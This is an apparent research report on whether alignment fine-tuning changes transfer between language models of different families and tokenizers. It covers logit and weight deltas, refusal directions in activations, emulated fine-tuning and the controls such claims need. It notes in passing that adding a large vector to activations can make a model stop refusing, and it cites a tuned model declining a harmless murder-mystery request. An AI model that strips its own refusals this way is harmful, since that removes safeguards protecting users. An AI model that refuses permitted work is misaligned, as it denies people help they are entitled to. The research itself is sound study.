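# Does an alignment fine-tuning delta transfer across model families and tokenizers?

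## What an alignment delta is and what counts as moving it

Language models become assistants in two stages. Pretraining on a large body of text produces a *base model*, which can continue almost any document but does not reliably answer questions or refuse dangerous ones. *Preference tuning* then trains the model on demonstrations and on judgments of better and worse answers, so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. The *alignment delta* is the difference between the tuned model and its base model. Several developers publish both, so anyone can compute the delta and try adding it to another model. The question is whether a delta from one model (the *donor*) produces the same behaviour in another (the *recipient*) when the two belong to different families and split text into different units.

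The evidence so far suggests that an alignment delta partly transfers across model families and tokenizers. Weight differences transfer easily between neighbouring checkpoints of one pretraining run, but are much harder to use when the donor and recipient come from separate runs. Directions in a model's internal activations and differences in output scores can transfer to another family after a conversion step. It is harder to say how much of the resulting behaviour comes from the delta, because some reported successes lack the comparison needed to determine this.

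### Three ways to write the change

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Its *tokenizer* is the fixed procedure that cuts text into tokens, and the list of all its tokens is the *vocabulary*. Given the text so far, $x$, the model computes a score for every token $v$ in the vocabulary. This score is the *logit*, $\ell(v \mid x)$, and the softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

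$$p(v \mid x) = \frac{e^{\ell(v \mid x)}}{\sum_u e^{\ell(u \mid x)}}$$

The model draws a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. The scores depend on two kinds of number. *Weights* are the strengths of the network's connections, which are set during training and then stay fixed. *Activations* are the intermediate values the network computes as it processes the text. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes each of several dozen layers as producing an internal state for every position in the text. Each state is a long list of numbers, whose length is the model's width.

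Pretraining adjusts a model's weights to make each next token in the corpus more probable, given the tokens before it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of processors, while the later stages need only moderate computing power. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the same kind of training on instructions paired with good responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards the answers that people prefer, normally through a separate reward model trained to predict their judgments. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses no reward model and, as *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) explains, trains on explicit comparisons of answers. This report uses "preference tuning" for all of these methods.

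The *logit delta* records what tuning did to the scores:

$$\Delta_{\text{logit}}(v \mid x) = \ell_{\text{tuned}}(v \mid x) - \ell_{\text{base}}(v \mid x)$$

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West et al., 2026) uses this quantity to find out what fine-tuning taught a model. Moving it means adding it to the recipient's logits at every step, which multiplies the recipient's probability for each token by the donor's ratio $p_{\text{tuned}}/p_{\text{base}}$ and then rescales. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov et al., 2023) gives the example of a user asking where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. A small tuned model favours places but can't pick out the right city, while a large base model has the facts but doesn't keep to the question. The ratio between the small tuned model and its own base favours places over years, and multiplying the large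 model's probabilities by it yields the right city. This method requires running three models for every token, the recipient and both models in the donor pair.

The *weight delta* is a subtraction of parameters:

$$\Delta_{\text{weight}} = \theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}}$$

Researchers also call an alignment delta a task vector, chat vector or diff vector. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) adds it once to the recipient model's parameters, after which the donor model is no longer needed.

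An *activation direction* is a vector that produces a behaviour when one adds it, times some coefficient, to a model's activations at a chosen layer. For refusal, *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) describes the usual recipe, a difference in means:

$$s = \operatorname{mean}(h \mid \text{harmful prompts}) - \operatorname{mean}(h \mid \text{harmless prompts})$$

where $h$ is the activation at that layer. This is a narrower object than the logit and weight deltas. It compares two sets of prompts inside one model, typically the tuned one, and so captures a single behaviour that tuning strengthened, not everything that tuning changed. Moving a refusal direction successfully says little about whether, for example, the habit of following instructions would move too.

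### Four gaps between donor and recipient

Papers use "transfer across models" for transfers that differ greatly in difficulty. The easiest is across a *checkpoint gap*, where donor and recipient are earlier and later states of the same training run. Lin and colleagues study this case with Llama 3.0 and 3.1 and with five saved checkpoints from a single run of OLMo 2, part of the Allen Institute for AI's open model family.

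A *size gap* separates models such as the 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, one of the pairs that Mitchell and colleagues study. They share a tokenizer, so one model's logit delta can be added to the other's logits, but its weight delta can't be added to the other's weights because the parameter arrays have different shapes. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) calls the problem "fundamentally ill-posed" in this case and looks for an update that has the same effect on the recipient's activations rather than the same parameter changes.

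With a *pretraining gap*, the two models have the same architecture but were pretrained separately. Their weight arrays match in shape, so one can add the delta, but the entries need not correspond. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed et al., 2025) explains that one can shuffle the hidden units inside a layer, along with the weights that lead into and out of them, without changing the output. The numbering of units is therefore arbitrary, and there is no reason for two runs from different random starting points to number them the same way. A change meant for unit 512 in the donor is applied to unit 512 in the recipient, which may do something different. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) notes that ordinary arithmetic on weight deltas assumes a shared starting point, and tries to remove that requirement.

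A *tokenizer gap* exists when the recipient comes from another family and has a different vocabulary. There is usually a pretraining gap too, and often a size gap, so when a transfer fails, we can't tell which gap caused the failure.

The table shows only whether the addition makes sense as arithmetic. It doesn't show whether the behaviour follows.

| Gap | Logit delta | Weight delta | Activation direction |
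|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | adds directly | adds directly | adds directly |
| Size | adds directly if the vocabulary is the same | array shapes differ | vector lengths differ |
| Pretraining | adds directly if the vocabulary is the same | shapes match, units do not | lengths match, axes do not |
| Tokenizer | entries do not correspond | as for pretraining, often size too | as for pretraining, often size too |

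The standard remedy for activations is a *map*, a function from one model's activation space to another's. Researchers fit it on both models' activations for the same texts. If the map is linear, with matrix $M$, then the recipient's version of a donor direction $s$ is $Ms$. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) points out that any constant offset in the map cancels, because a direction is a difference between two states.

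Model family names don't reliably show what kind of transfer a paper has tested. For weights, the relevant distinction is *lineage*, meaning descent from the same pretraining run. Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent if their random initialisations were independent, even if both trained on the same data. By that standard, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B are not independent of Llama 3.1 8B, since Meta made them by pruning it. StripedHyena-7B shares layers with Mistral-7B despite its different name.

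Model names are also a poor guide to whether two tokenizers are similar. Llama 3 and Llama 4 share less than half their vocabulary, according to *TokDrift* (2025). OLMo 2 and Llama 3 come from different developers, but both built their vocabularies on the one OpenAI used for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, as *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) moves a logit delta from OLMo 2 1B to Llama 3.1 8B, so its transfer crosses model families but probably involves only a mild change of tokenizer.

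Separating the two effects properly would require models that differ only in their tokenizers. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) provides fourteen models with different tokenizers but the same architecture, data sources and initialisation. They are small base models (about a billion parameters), and because each trained on the same number of tokens, those with longer tokens saw more text. Tuning one and moving its delta to another would still come close to testing the effect of changing the tokenizer alone.

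### Why token scores do not simply add

In an example from *Bridging the Tokenizer Gap*, by Wang, Jing and colleagues, one tokenizer keeps the word "carrier" in "the flag carrier" whole and another splits it into "car" and "rier". Suppose the donor splits the word, and tuning raised its score for "car" after "the flag" by 3 because good answers to the user's question name the national airline. In the donor, this increase favours "carrier". In the recipient, "car" is the word for a vehicle, so adding 3 to its score pushes the model towards "the flag car". The recipient's token "carrier" should have gained but gets nothing, because the donor's delta has no entry for it. The paper describes this error in distillation, where a student model trains on a teacher's scores, but it applies to a delta in the same way.

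Token positions can also stop matching. *X-Token* (2026) gives the example of "201", which is one token for Llama 3.2 and three (2, 0, 1) for Qwen 3, so the text after that number falls at different positions for the two models. *CSD* (Yang, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2026) describes two mismatches. At the same position, the models may have read different text, and even after the same text, their probabilities belong to different vocabulary entries.

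What one can compare is the probability of a whole stretch of text that begins and ends at a token boundary in both models. For the donor here that is

$$\log p(\text{car} \mid x) + \log p(\text{rier} \mid x, \text{car})$$

and its counterpart in the recipient is the single term $\log p(\text{carrier} \mid x)$. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier*, build a distillation method on sums of this kind. That works for training on text that already exists. Generating new text with a borrowed delta asks for more, because the recipient needs an adjusted score for every token it might write next, including all the ones it won't choose. Hayase and colleagues get round this by converting each model's predictions from tokens to bytes, the small units in which computers store all text, so that donor and recipient have the same 256 options at each step.

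### Recovered share

A delta can improve a recipient and still deliver only a fraction of what tuning would have done. The *recovered share* measures that fraction. With $S$ for the score on some benchmark,

$$R = \frac{S(\text{recipient} + \text{delta}) - S(\text{recipient})}{S(\text{recipient tuned directly}) - S(\text{recipient})}$$

Lin and colleagues report scores that can be used to calculate the recovered share. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the Llama 3.1 8B base model scores 56.6%. Adding the weight delta from Llama 3.0 raises this to 79.8%, while Meta's own tuned Llama 3.1 scores 86.5%. The delta therefore recovers 23.2 of the 29.9 points gained by direct tuning, or 78%. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the three scores are 66.8%, 65.1% and 72.9%. The recovered share there is minus 28%, even though the delta lowers the score by only 1.7 points, because direct tuning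 gained only 6.1. A recovered share is hard to interpret without knowing the benchmark and how much direct tuning gained on it.

The denominator is also a fair baseline only if direct tuning used the donor's recipe. It probably didn't for the two Llamas, because the base models score within a point of each other on GSM8K while the tuned ones are more than five points apart. Part of the missing 22% may therefore reflect better tuning in the newer model rather than a loss in transfer. Lin and colleagues get a cleaner comparison with their OLMo 2 checkpoints by tuning donor and recipient on identical data.

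Supporting a claim about refusal requires both the refusal rate on harmful prompts and *over-refusal*, the rate at which the model refuses harmless requests. A recipient that refuses every request would recover the full gain on harmful prompts but be useless.

### The controls a transfer claim needs

Calculating the recovered share requires a directly tuned recipient for comparison, but papers often don't report one. Hayase and colleagues, for instance, report the base recipient, the tuned donor and the combination, but no tuned Llama 3.1 8B.

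They do report the donor's score alone, which matters a great deal for logit deltas because the tuned donor still runs inside the combined system. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, the base recipient scores 0.88, while the combination and the small OLMo donor alone both score 33.5. This is what one would expect if the donor accounted for the whole gain, so the jump from 0.88 is not by itself good evidence of transfer. On GSM8K, however, the combination reaches 76.6 while neither model alone gets past 56, so the donor alone can't explain every gain. Mitchell and colleagues build this control into their scale, which puts the small tuned model at 0 and the large tuned model at 1.

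A transferred delta might also change behavior only because of its size. A large enough vector added to the activations can make a model stop refusing, whatever the vector represents. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) therefore compares a transferred direction with a random direction and with one transferred through a map fitted on shuffled pairs, using the recipient's own vector as the ceiling. For logit and weight deltas, the natural controls are noise of the same size or the difference between two checkpoints that never had preference tuning.

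The simplest control is a prompt. Laubrock cites earlier work in which a suitable prompt to a base model produced much of the behaviour of a fully tuned one. If a prompt works as well as the delta, the delta has added little that the recipient lacked. The base score in the recovered share also depends heavily on the prompt. Lin and colleagues report 66.8% on MMLU for the Llama 3.1 8B base model, while Hayase and colleagues, who ask it to reason step by step without worked examples, report 27.8%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A delta that raises the lower score may only be teaching the model to answer in the expected format. For refusal, the matching control is a fixed opening phrase. If starting every reply to a harmful request with "I can't help with that" works as well as the delta, the delta may have changed little beyond the opening line.

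### Why the recipient should be a base model

Many experiments use a recipient that has already had preference tuning. This is a weaker test, because the recipient already contains the behaviour and the borrowed delta may only have to switch it on or off. Using a fitted map adds another problem. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) warns that a flexible map can synthesise the recipient's own refusal direction, in which case the steering works even if the donor's direction contributed nothing. The paper therefore repeats the test with an orthogonal map, which can only rotate, and also sends a random direction through the same map. These controls address the problem with the map, but an experiment on a tuned recipient still doesn't test whether refusal can be *installed*, which is what moving an alignment delta is supposed to do.

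A base model is a better recipient, but some base models already refuse some harmful instructions, and researchers can extract a refusal direction from them, as *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) recounts. The paper also finds that post-training changes this direction, so the base model's version has only a limited effect in the tuned model. To measure how many refusals a delta adds, an experimenter first has to count how many the recipient produces without it.

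## The case that the change is portable because pretraining supplies the abilities

If some base models refuse harmful requests before anyone has tuned them to, preference tuning can't be the only source of refusal. Pretraining may supply it. The web contains patient explanations and polite refusals alongside insults and spam, and a model that has learned to continue all of it can already write like a careful assistant, though it doesn't by default. On this view, tuning does little more than change that default. Two models pretrained on broadly similar text would both be able to write like an assistant, and whatever makes one do so by default should also work on the other.

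This works only if tuning changes little beyond the selection, and if the selection can be described in terms of text, without referring to the donor's internal workings.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, May 2023) gave this view its best-known form, the *superficial alignment hypothesis*. It holds that a model gains nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that tuning teaches it which of its learned formats to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for tuning.

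The LIMA paper tested the idea that pretraining supplies the abilities by fine-tuning the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 prompts with good answers, without reinforcement learning. Three quarters of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit writing forum, and the team wrote most of the rest. Crowd workers then compared the answers of the resulting model, also called LIMA, to 300 prompts with those of the leading assistants of April 2023. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model tuned with RLHF, in 65%. LIMA also tended to beat a version of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

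A thousand examples can turn a strong base model into a decent general assistant, but the evidence on refusal is thinner. Only 13 of the training prompts were toxic or malevolent. The tuned model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, including only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. This suggests that refusal takes more training than tone, though ten prompts are too few to be sure. Needing little data also doesn't show that the change is portable, because a thousand examples could still change a model's weights in a way that works only in that model. Later critics attacked the superficial alignment hypothesis itself, partly because, as *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) notes, it leaves "knowledge" and "capabilities" undefined.

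### How few token choices change

More direct evidence came from *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, December 2023), which compared tuned models with their base models one token at a time. A tuned model first answered a question, always choosing its most probable token. The researchers then gave the base model the question and the answer up to each position, and checked where it ranked the tuned model's next token. Across 1,000 questions, the base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time on average and in the top three 92.2% of the time. The paper reports that the token fell outside the top three at 5–7% of positions for three model pairs built on Llama 2 and Mistral, slightly below the 7.8% implied by the average.

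The tokens that did shift were mostly words that set the style of an answer, such as "However", "Here", "sorry" and "cannot". The facts mostly came from the base model. In one example, the tuned model answered "Chihuahua", and the base model also ranked that word first when given the start of the tuned model's answer. The two models differed most at the start of an answer and less as it went on.

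This way of counting overstates the evidence for the hypothesis, because the base model always continues text that the tuned model began. After "I cannot help with", almost any language model will write the rest of a refusal, and those positions count as unchanged even if the base model alone would have written a recipe for explosives. A few shifted tokens may therefore make the whole difference between refusing and complying.

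*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, shows that a few tokens can account for the gain from reinforcement learning. The training used problems with checkable answers, which isn't preference tuning but allows the same comparison. The base model, Qwen2.5 32B, solved about 8% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition. When one of the trained versions chose fewer than 4% of the tokens, about 38 per response, and the base model wrote the rest, accuracy rose to 25%, the same as the trained model's. When the trained model wrote the response but the base model chose about 29 of the tokens, the gain disappeared. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model changed far more positions, so how sparse the change is depends on the training method.

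Lin, Ravichander and colleagues also tried to get the behaviour without tuning. Their method, URIAL, adds 1,011 tokens before the user's question, consisting of a general instruction and three worked examples. In one example, the assistant declines a request for ways to torture a friend and offers constructive advice. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the resulting answers from 1 to 5 on several qualities.

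| Base model | Average with URIAL | Average of the tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.74 | 4.67 |

Llama 2 7B's safety score rose from 1.57 with a bare template to 4.29 with URIAL and 4.97 with eight examples, compared with 5.00 for Meta's tuned version. The score covers only harmful prompts, so it doesn't penalise over-refusal. The paper mentions over-refusal only in an anecdote about the tuned 70B model declining to suggest a twist for a murder mystery.

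This may be the best evidence for portability in the early work, because the same page of text produced the behaviour in models from two families. Text also needs no conversion between tokenizers. But the result complicates the case for moving a delta, because the prompt is also the control that the delta has to beat. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues say that tuning may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and interactive agents.

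### From tuning to a reward

To move the change from one model to another, *emulated fine-tuning*, Mitchell and colleagues' method, adds the donor's logit delta to the recipient's logits. The method's derivation gives a reason to expect this to work.

It starts by treating tuning as a search for high reward on a leash. Write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model answers prompt $x$ with the complete response $y$, and $r(x,y)$ for a reward that says how good the response is. Tuning looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

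$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

The second term penalizes the tuned model for drifting from its base, as measured by the KL divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{base}})$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

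The best model multiplies the base probability of each response by a factor that grows with its reward, and $Z(x)$ makes the results sum to one. To see why this is optimal, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Substituting that expression into the objective cancels the base model and leaves $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the objective is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the result as a Bayesian update, with the base model as the prior.

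Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the equation for the reward in reverse, to read a reward off a pair of models. The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it can't affect which response is better, and one can drop it. Setting $\beta = 1$ only fixes the scale. What remains is the *implicit reward*:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)}$$

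The tuned model is then exactly its base model times $e^{\hat r}$. Mitchell and colleagues assign what the model learned in pretraining to the first factor and what it learned in tuning to the second. Emulated fine-tuning keeps the second factor and replaces the first with another base model:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z'(x)}\, \pi_{\text{recipient}}(y \mid x)\, \frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)}$$

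By the same proof, $\pi_{\text{new}}$ is the exact optimum for the donor's implicit reward when the KL penalty is measured against the recipient. A supporter of portability can therefore argue that adding the delta gives the same result as tuning the recipient on that reward to convergence. The reward is a score for a text, and a text should get the same score whichever model wrote it.

Transferring the reward exactly doesn't guarantee the same refusal rate. Suppose a harmful prompt has only two possible responses, a refusal and a compliant answer. The donor's base model refuses 20% of the time and the tuned donor 80%, so tuning multiplies the probability of refusing by 4 and of complying by 0.25. Applying these ratios to a recipient that starts at 5% gives weights of $0.05 \times 4 = 0.2$ for refusing and $0.95 \times 0.25 = 0.2375$ for complying, so it refuses about 46% of the time. A developer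 tuning the recipient directly would probably have continued until it refused about as often as the donor.

### What the token-by-token version leaves out

The sum in $Z'(x)$ runs over every possible response, which is far too many to compute. Mitchell and colleagues instead rescale at each token:

$$\tilde\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{1}{Z_t}\, \pi_{\text{recipient}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\, \frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

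Here $y_{<t}$ is the response so far, and $Z_t$ is a sum over the vocabulary, which is easy to compute. This is the same as adding the delta to the logits.

The exact rule for the next token includes a factor that the shortcut omits. For each candidate token, this factor is the donor's ratio for the rest of the response, averaged over all the ways the recipient might continue. When the recipient is the donor's own base model, the average equals 1 for every candidate and the shortcut is exact. With any other recipient, the average can differ between candidates, so the shortcut may be inexact. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) gives the exact token-level solution, which includes a similar look-ahead value.

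For example, if the recipient tends to follow "However" with a long digression and the donor's reward penalizes digressions, the exact rule would make "However" less likely in advance, whereas the shortcut would take effect only once the digression has begun. The shortcut's error should be small when the recipient continues text much as the donor's base model does, and could be larger across families, where continuations differ more.

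Rare tokens are another problem, because the ratio of two tiny probabilities can be very large. Mitchell and colleagues tried switching off the larger model's correction for tokens to which the small tuned model gave low probability. The mildest version cut factual errors from 0.300 to 0.289 per prompt, and a stricter one raised them to 0.352. Neither change is large, so rare tokens don't seem to have been a serious problem for the Llama 2 models they tested.

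### A reward for any two models

The derivation is weaker support than it can appear, because it applies to any two models $p$ and $q$ that give every response some probability, even if no tuning took place. Since $q = p \times (q/p)$, the log ratio $\log(q/p)$ is an implicit reward for which $q$ is the optimal tuning of $p$. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) computes such a reward between the base models of Llama and Gemma, which come from Meta and Google. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, likewise point out that the two models needn't be related by reinforcement learning, or even be the same size.

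So the existence of an implicit reward doesn't show that the change is portable. The reward captures every difference between two models, including unwanted ones. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues found that Mistral 7B with their prompt correctly answered that Facebook had renamed its parent company Meta, while the tuned Mistral 7B Instruct generated an answer denying any change of name. If tuning caused that mistake, the delta includes it and would push any recipient towards the wrong answer. Experiments are needed to determine whether the useful part of the ratio dominates in a new model.

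Later work still builds on the hope that the change transfers. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses a small model's before-and-after ratio as a reward for training a stronger one. The reasoning is that the small model's final behaviour mixes the improvement with the model's own limits, while the ratio should isolate the improvement. But the ratio can also reflect what the small model lost in training.

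### Whole responses and single tokens

The implicit reward for a complete response hardly depends on the recipient's tokenizer, because the response is decoded into ordinary text before the donor pair tokenizes it with its own tokenizer and scores it. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024; a different team from LIMA's) uses this to steer models with other vocabularies by scoring several candidate passages and keeping the best.

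A tokenizer could cut the same string in many ways, and a model gives each of them some probability, so the true probability of a text is the sum over all of them. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) proves that computing this sum exactly is #P-hard, which in practice means infeasible for long texts. But Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, estimated the sum by sampling and found that using only the standard tokenization changed the log-likelihood by at most 0.5% in most cases. The gap was larger for text with long, complex words.

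The per-token form lacks this flexibility because each of its entries corresponds to a token in the donor's vocabulary. Emulated fine-tuning and proxy-tuning, a closely related method, therefore require a shared vocabulary.

The delta transfers most easily between tokenizers as a score on finished text, but this form is weaker for installing new behaviour because it can only select among responses that the recipient actually produces. If a base model complies with a harmful request in all sixteen attempts, selecting by the donor's reward can yield the least bad response but not a refusal. Adjusting token scores can produce a refusal by raising the probabilities of "I" and then "cannot" from low to high.

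### What happened when pretraining and tuning came from different sizes

Mitchell and colleagues tested the idea in three model families. For Llama 2 (7 and 70 billion parameters) and Falcon (7 and 180 billion), they used a small and a large base model and a tuned version of each. For Llama 1, they used base models with 7 and 65 billion parameters and Vicuna models with 7 and 33 billion. The Vicuna models were tuned on users' conversations with ChatGPT.

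In each family, the experiment compared the two tuned models with two hybrids. *Up-scaling* adds the small pair's delta to the large base model, and *down-scaling* adds the large pair's delta to the small base model. All four systems answered 256 prompts from Anthropic-HH, a set of everyday chatbot requests, and 256 from ELI5. ELI5 is a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations of topics such as science and history. GPT-4 counted the factual errors in each answer and estimated the probability that an extremely critical user would be completely satisfied with it.

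Scaling up pretraining mostly improved factuality, while scaling up tuning mostly improved helpfulness. Averaged over the three families and both sets of prompts, up-scaling captured nearly 70% of the factuality gain from replacing the small tuned model with the large tuned one. This fits the view well, because the large base model has learned more facts, and a delta from a model with at most a tenth of its parameters is enough to get those facts into its answers.

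For Llama 2, the up-scaled system and the small tuned model agreed closely at most token positions and differed sharply at a few. In an answer about the calories in a cup of cauliflower, one of the differences was the number of calories. The large base model corrected that fact in a sentence whose form came from the small tuned model. This complements the URIAL finding that tuning changed the style of answers and left most of the facts alone.

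The 70% is a share of the factuality gap between the small tuned model and the large tuned model. Both are already assistants, so it doesn't measure how much alignment was recovered. The recipient also supplies the factual knowledge, so the figure measures how much of the large model's knowledge survives the borrowed delta. Helpfulness is a better test of the delta itself. If tuning only selected a format, a 7B model's delta should be as good as a 70B model's, and up-scaling should have closed the helpfulness gap too. Up-scaling did bring some consistent improvement in helpfulness, but the larger gains came from the larger models' deltas. The experiment can't show whether this is because tuning teaches a large model things that a small one can't learn or because the developers tuned the large models better.

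The factuality scores are noisy. On 100 answers to ELI5 questions, GPT-4 and human annotators agreed only 61% of the time on whether an answer contained any error. The researchers then checked 30 of the disagreements and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them. This suggests that GPT-4 checked facts better than the annotators did, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 was reliable.

In another experiment, the team tuned Llama 2 7B with DPO once for helpfulness alone and once for harmlessness alone, then blended the two implicit rewards. Behaviour shifted smoothly between the two goals as the proportions changed. Adding the blend to the 70B base model gave a better trade-off than the 7B model could reach, with no further training. This is the closest the work comes to transferring refusal between models, and it is encouraging, but the team measured GPT-4's ratings of helpfulness and harm rather than refusal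 rates on harmful and harmless requests.

Every pair in these experiments came from one family, including Vicuna, which descends from Llama 1. The donor and recipient shared a vocabulary and probably learned from much the same text. The token-by-token shortcut and the assumption of common abilities are both safest under those conditions. Nobody added a Llama 2 delta to a Falcon base model, and the method as it stands couldn't have done so because their vocabularies differ.

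## The case that the change belongs to the model it was trained in

Emulated fine-tuning worked between similar models from one developer, so its success is compatible with the delta being an edit specific to one network. Such an edit would be like a correction written for one edition of a book, such as "delete the twelfth word on page 40", which would remove the wrong word from any other edition. If so, a delta should work in the donor's close relatives and fail elsewhere, even in a model that would behave just as well after its own tuning.

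### Weights have no shared coordinates

Take a network with one input and two hidden units:

$$f(x) = \operatorname{relu}(x) + 2\operatorname{relu}(-x)$$

The function relu keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The first hidden unit is therefore active for positive inputs and the second for negative ones, with output weights of 1 and 2. A copy with the units swapped computes the same function: its first unit computes $\operatorname{relu}(-x)$ with an output weight of 2, and its second computes $\operatorname{relu}(x)$ with an output weight of 1. Suppose tuning adds 1 to the original's first output weight, and someone applies the same delta to the copy.

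| Network | $f(3)$ | $f(-3)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Either one, before the change | 3 | 6 |
| Original, after adding 1 to its first output weight | 6 | 6 |
| Copy, after adding 1 to its first output weight | 3 | 9 |

The delta doubles the original's output for positive inputs, but in the copy it leaves the output for positive inputs unchanged and raises the output for negative inputs by half.

The swap is a small case of the shuffling that Zhu and colleagues describe. For a layer with weights $W_1$ and biases $b_1$, followed by a layer with weights $W_2$, a permutation matrix $P$ gives the shuffled version:

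$$W_1' = PW_1, \qquad b_1' = Pb_1, \qquad W_2' = W_2P^\top$$

This freedom is called *permutation symmetry*. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) puts the number of such reorderings at about $10^{55109}$ for ResNet-50, a common image classifier.

Rescaling a network's units, like reordering them, can change its weights without changing its function. If we replace $\operatorname{relu}(x)$ in the toy network with $\operatorname{relu}(10x)$ and cut its output weight from 1 to 0.1, the function stays the same, but adding 1 to that weight now takes $f(3)$ from 3 to 33. Ainsworth and colleagues mention this kind of rescaling, and the movement of features between layers, as symmetries that their method does not address.

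### How far renumbering helps

If two networks differ only in the order of their units, one can reorder the delta to match. Adding 1 to the copy's *second* output weight gives $f(3) = 6$ and $f(-3) = 6$, as in the tuned original. Separately trained networks aren't exact copies, though, so one can only pair each unit with its closest counterpart. Ainsworth and colleagues do this by comparing either the units' weights or their activations on the same data. Finding the best pairing by weights across all layers at once is NP-hard, so an exact solution is impractical for large networks. Their method instead improves the pairing one layer at a time while holding the other layers fixed, and usually finishes within minutes.

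To judge a pairing, they mix the two networks. Averaging the weights of the toy network and its unmatched copy gives a useless result: the input weights 1 and −1 cancel, both hidden units output zero, and so does the network, whatever the input. The *loss barrier* measures such damage along the straight line between two sets of weights:

$$\max_{0 \le \lambda \le 1} \mathcal{L}\big((1-\lambda)\theta_A + \lambda\theta_B\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_A) + \mathcal{L}(\theta_B)\big)$$

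where $\mathcal{L}$ is the error on the task. Two networks with no barrier between them have *linear mode connectivity*.

After matching, the barrier disappeared for small networks that classify handwritten digits and for very wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The barrier remained for narrower ResNets. On ImageNet, a much harder set of images, matching cut the barrier by 67%. The researchers suspect that wider networks would do better on ImageNet, and note that a failed search can't prove that no good permutation exists.

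So one can undo much of the symmetry, at least in image classifiers that share an architecture and learned the same task. Two language models from different developers are a harder case. A low barrier shows only that two networks' weights can be averaged with little loss in performance on a task both learned, not that an edit to one will have the same effect in the other.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose attention layers consist of separate *heads*. A permutation that mixes units from different heads changes what the network computes. In *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025) therefore match whole heads first, then the units within each pair. They compare heads by their singular values, which don't change when a matrix's rows or columns are reordered. They then permute a weight delta accordingly and add it to a separately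 pretrained model. In later work, *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models*, several of the same researchers report that a large gap remains between a delta moved this way and direct fine-tuning.

The argument from coordinates applies mainly to transferring weight deltas. It is weaker for activation directions, because a fitted map can correct for both reordering and rescaling. It doesn't apply to logit deltas between models with the same vocabulary.

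### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

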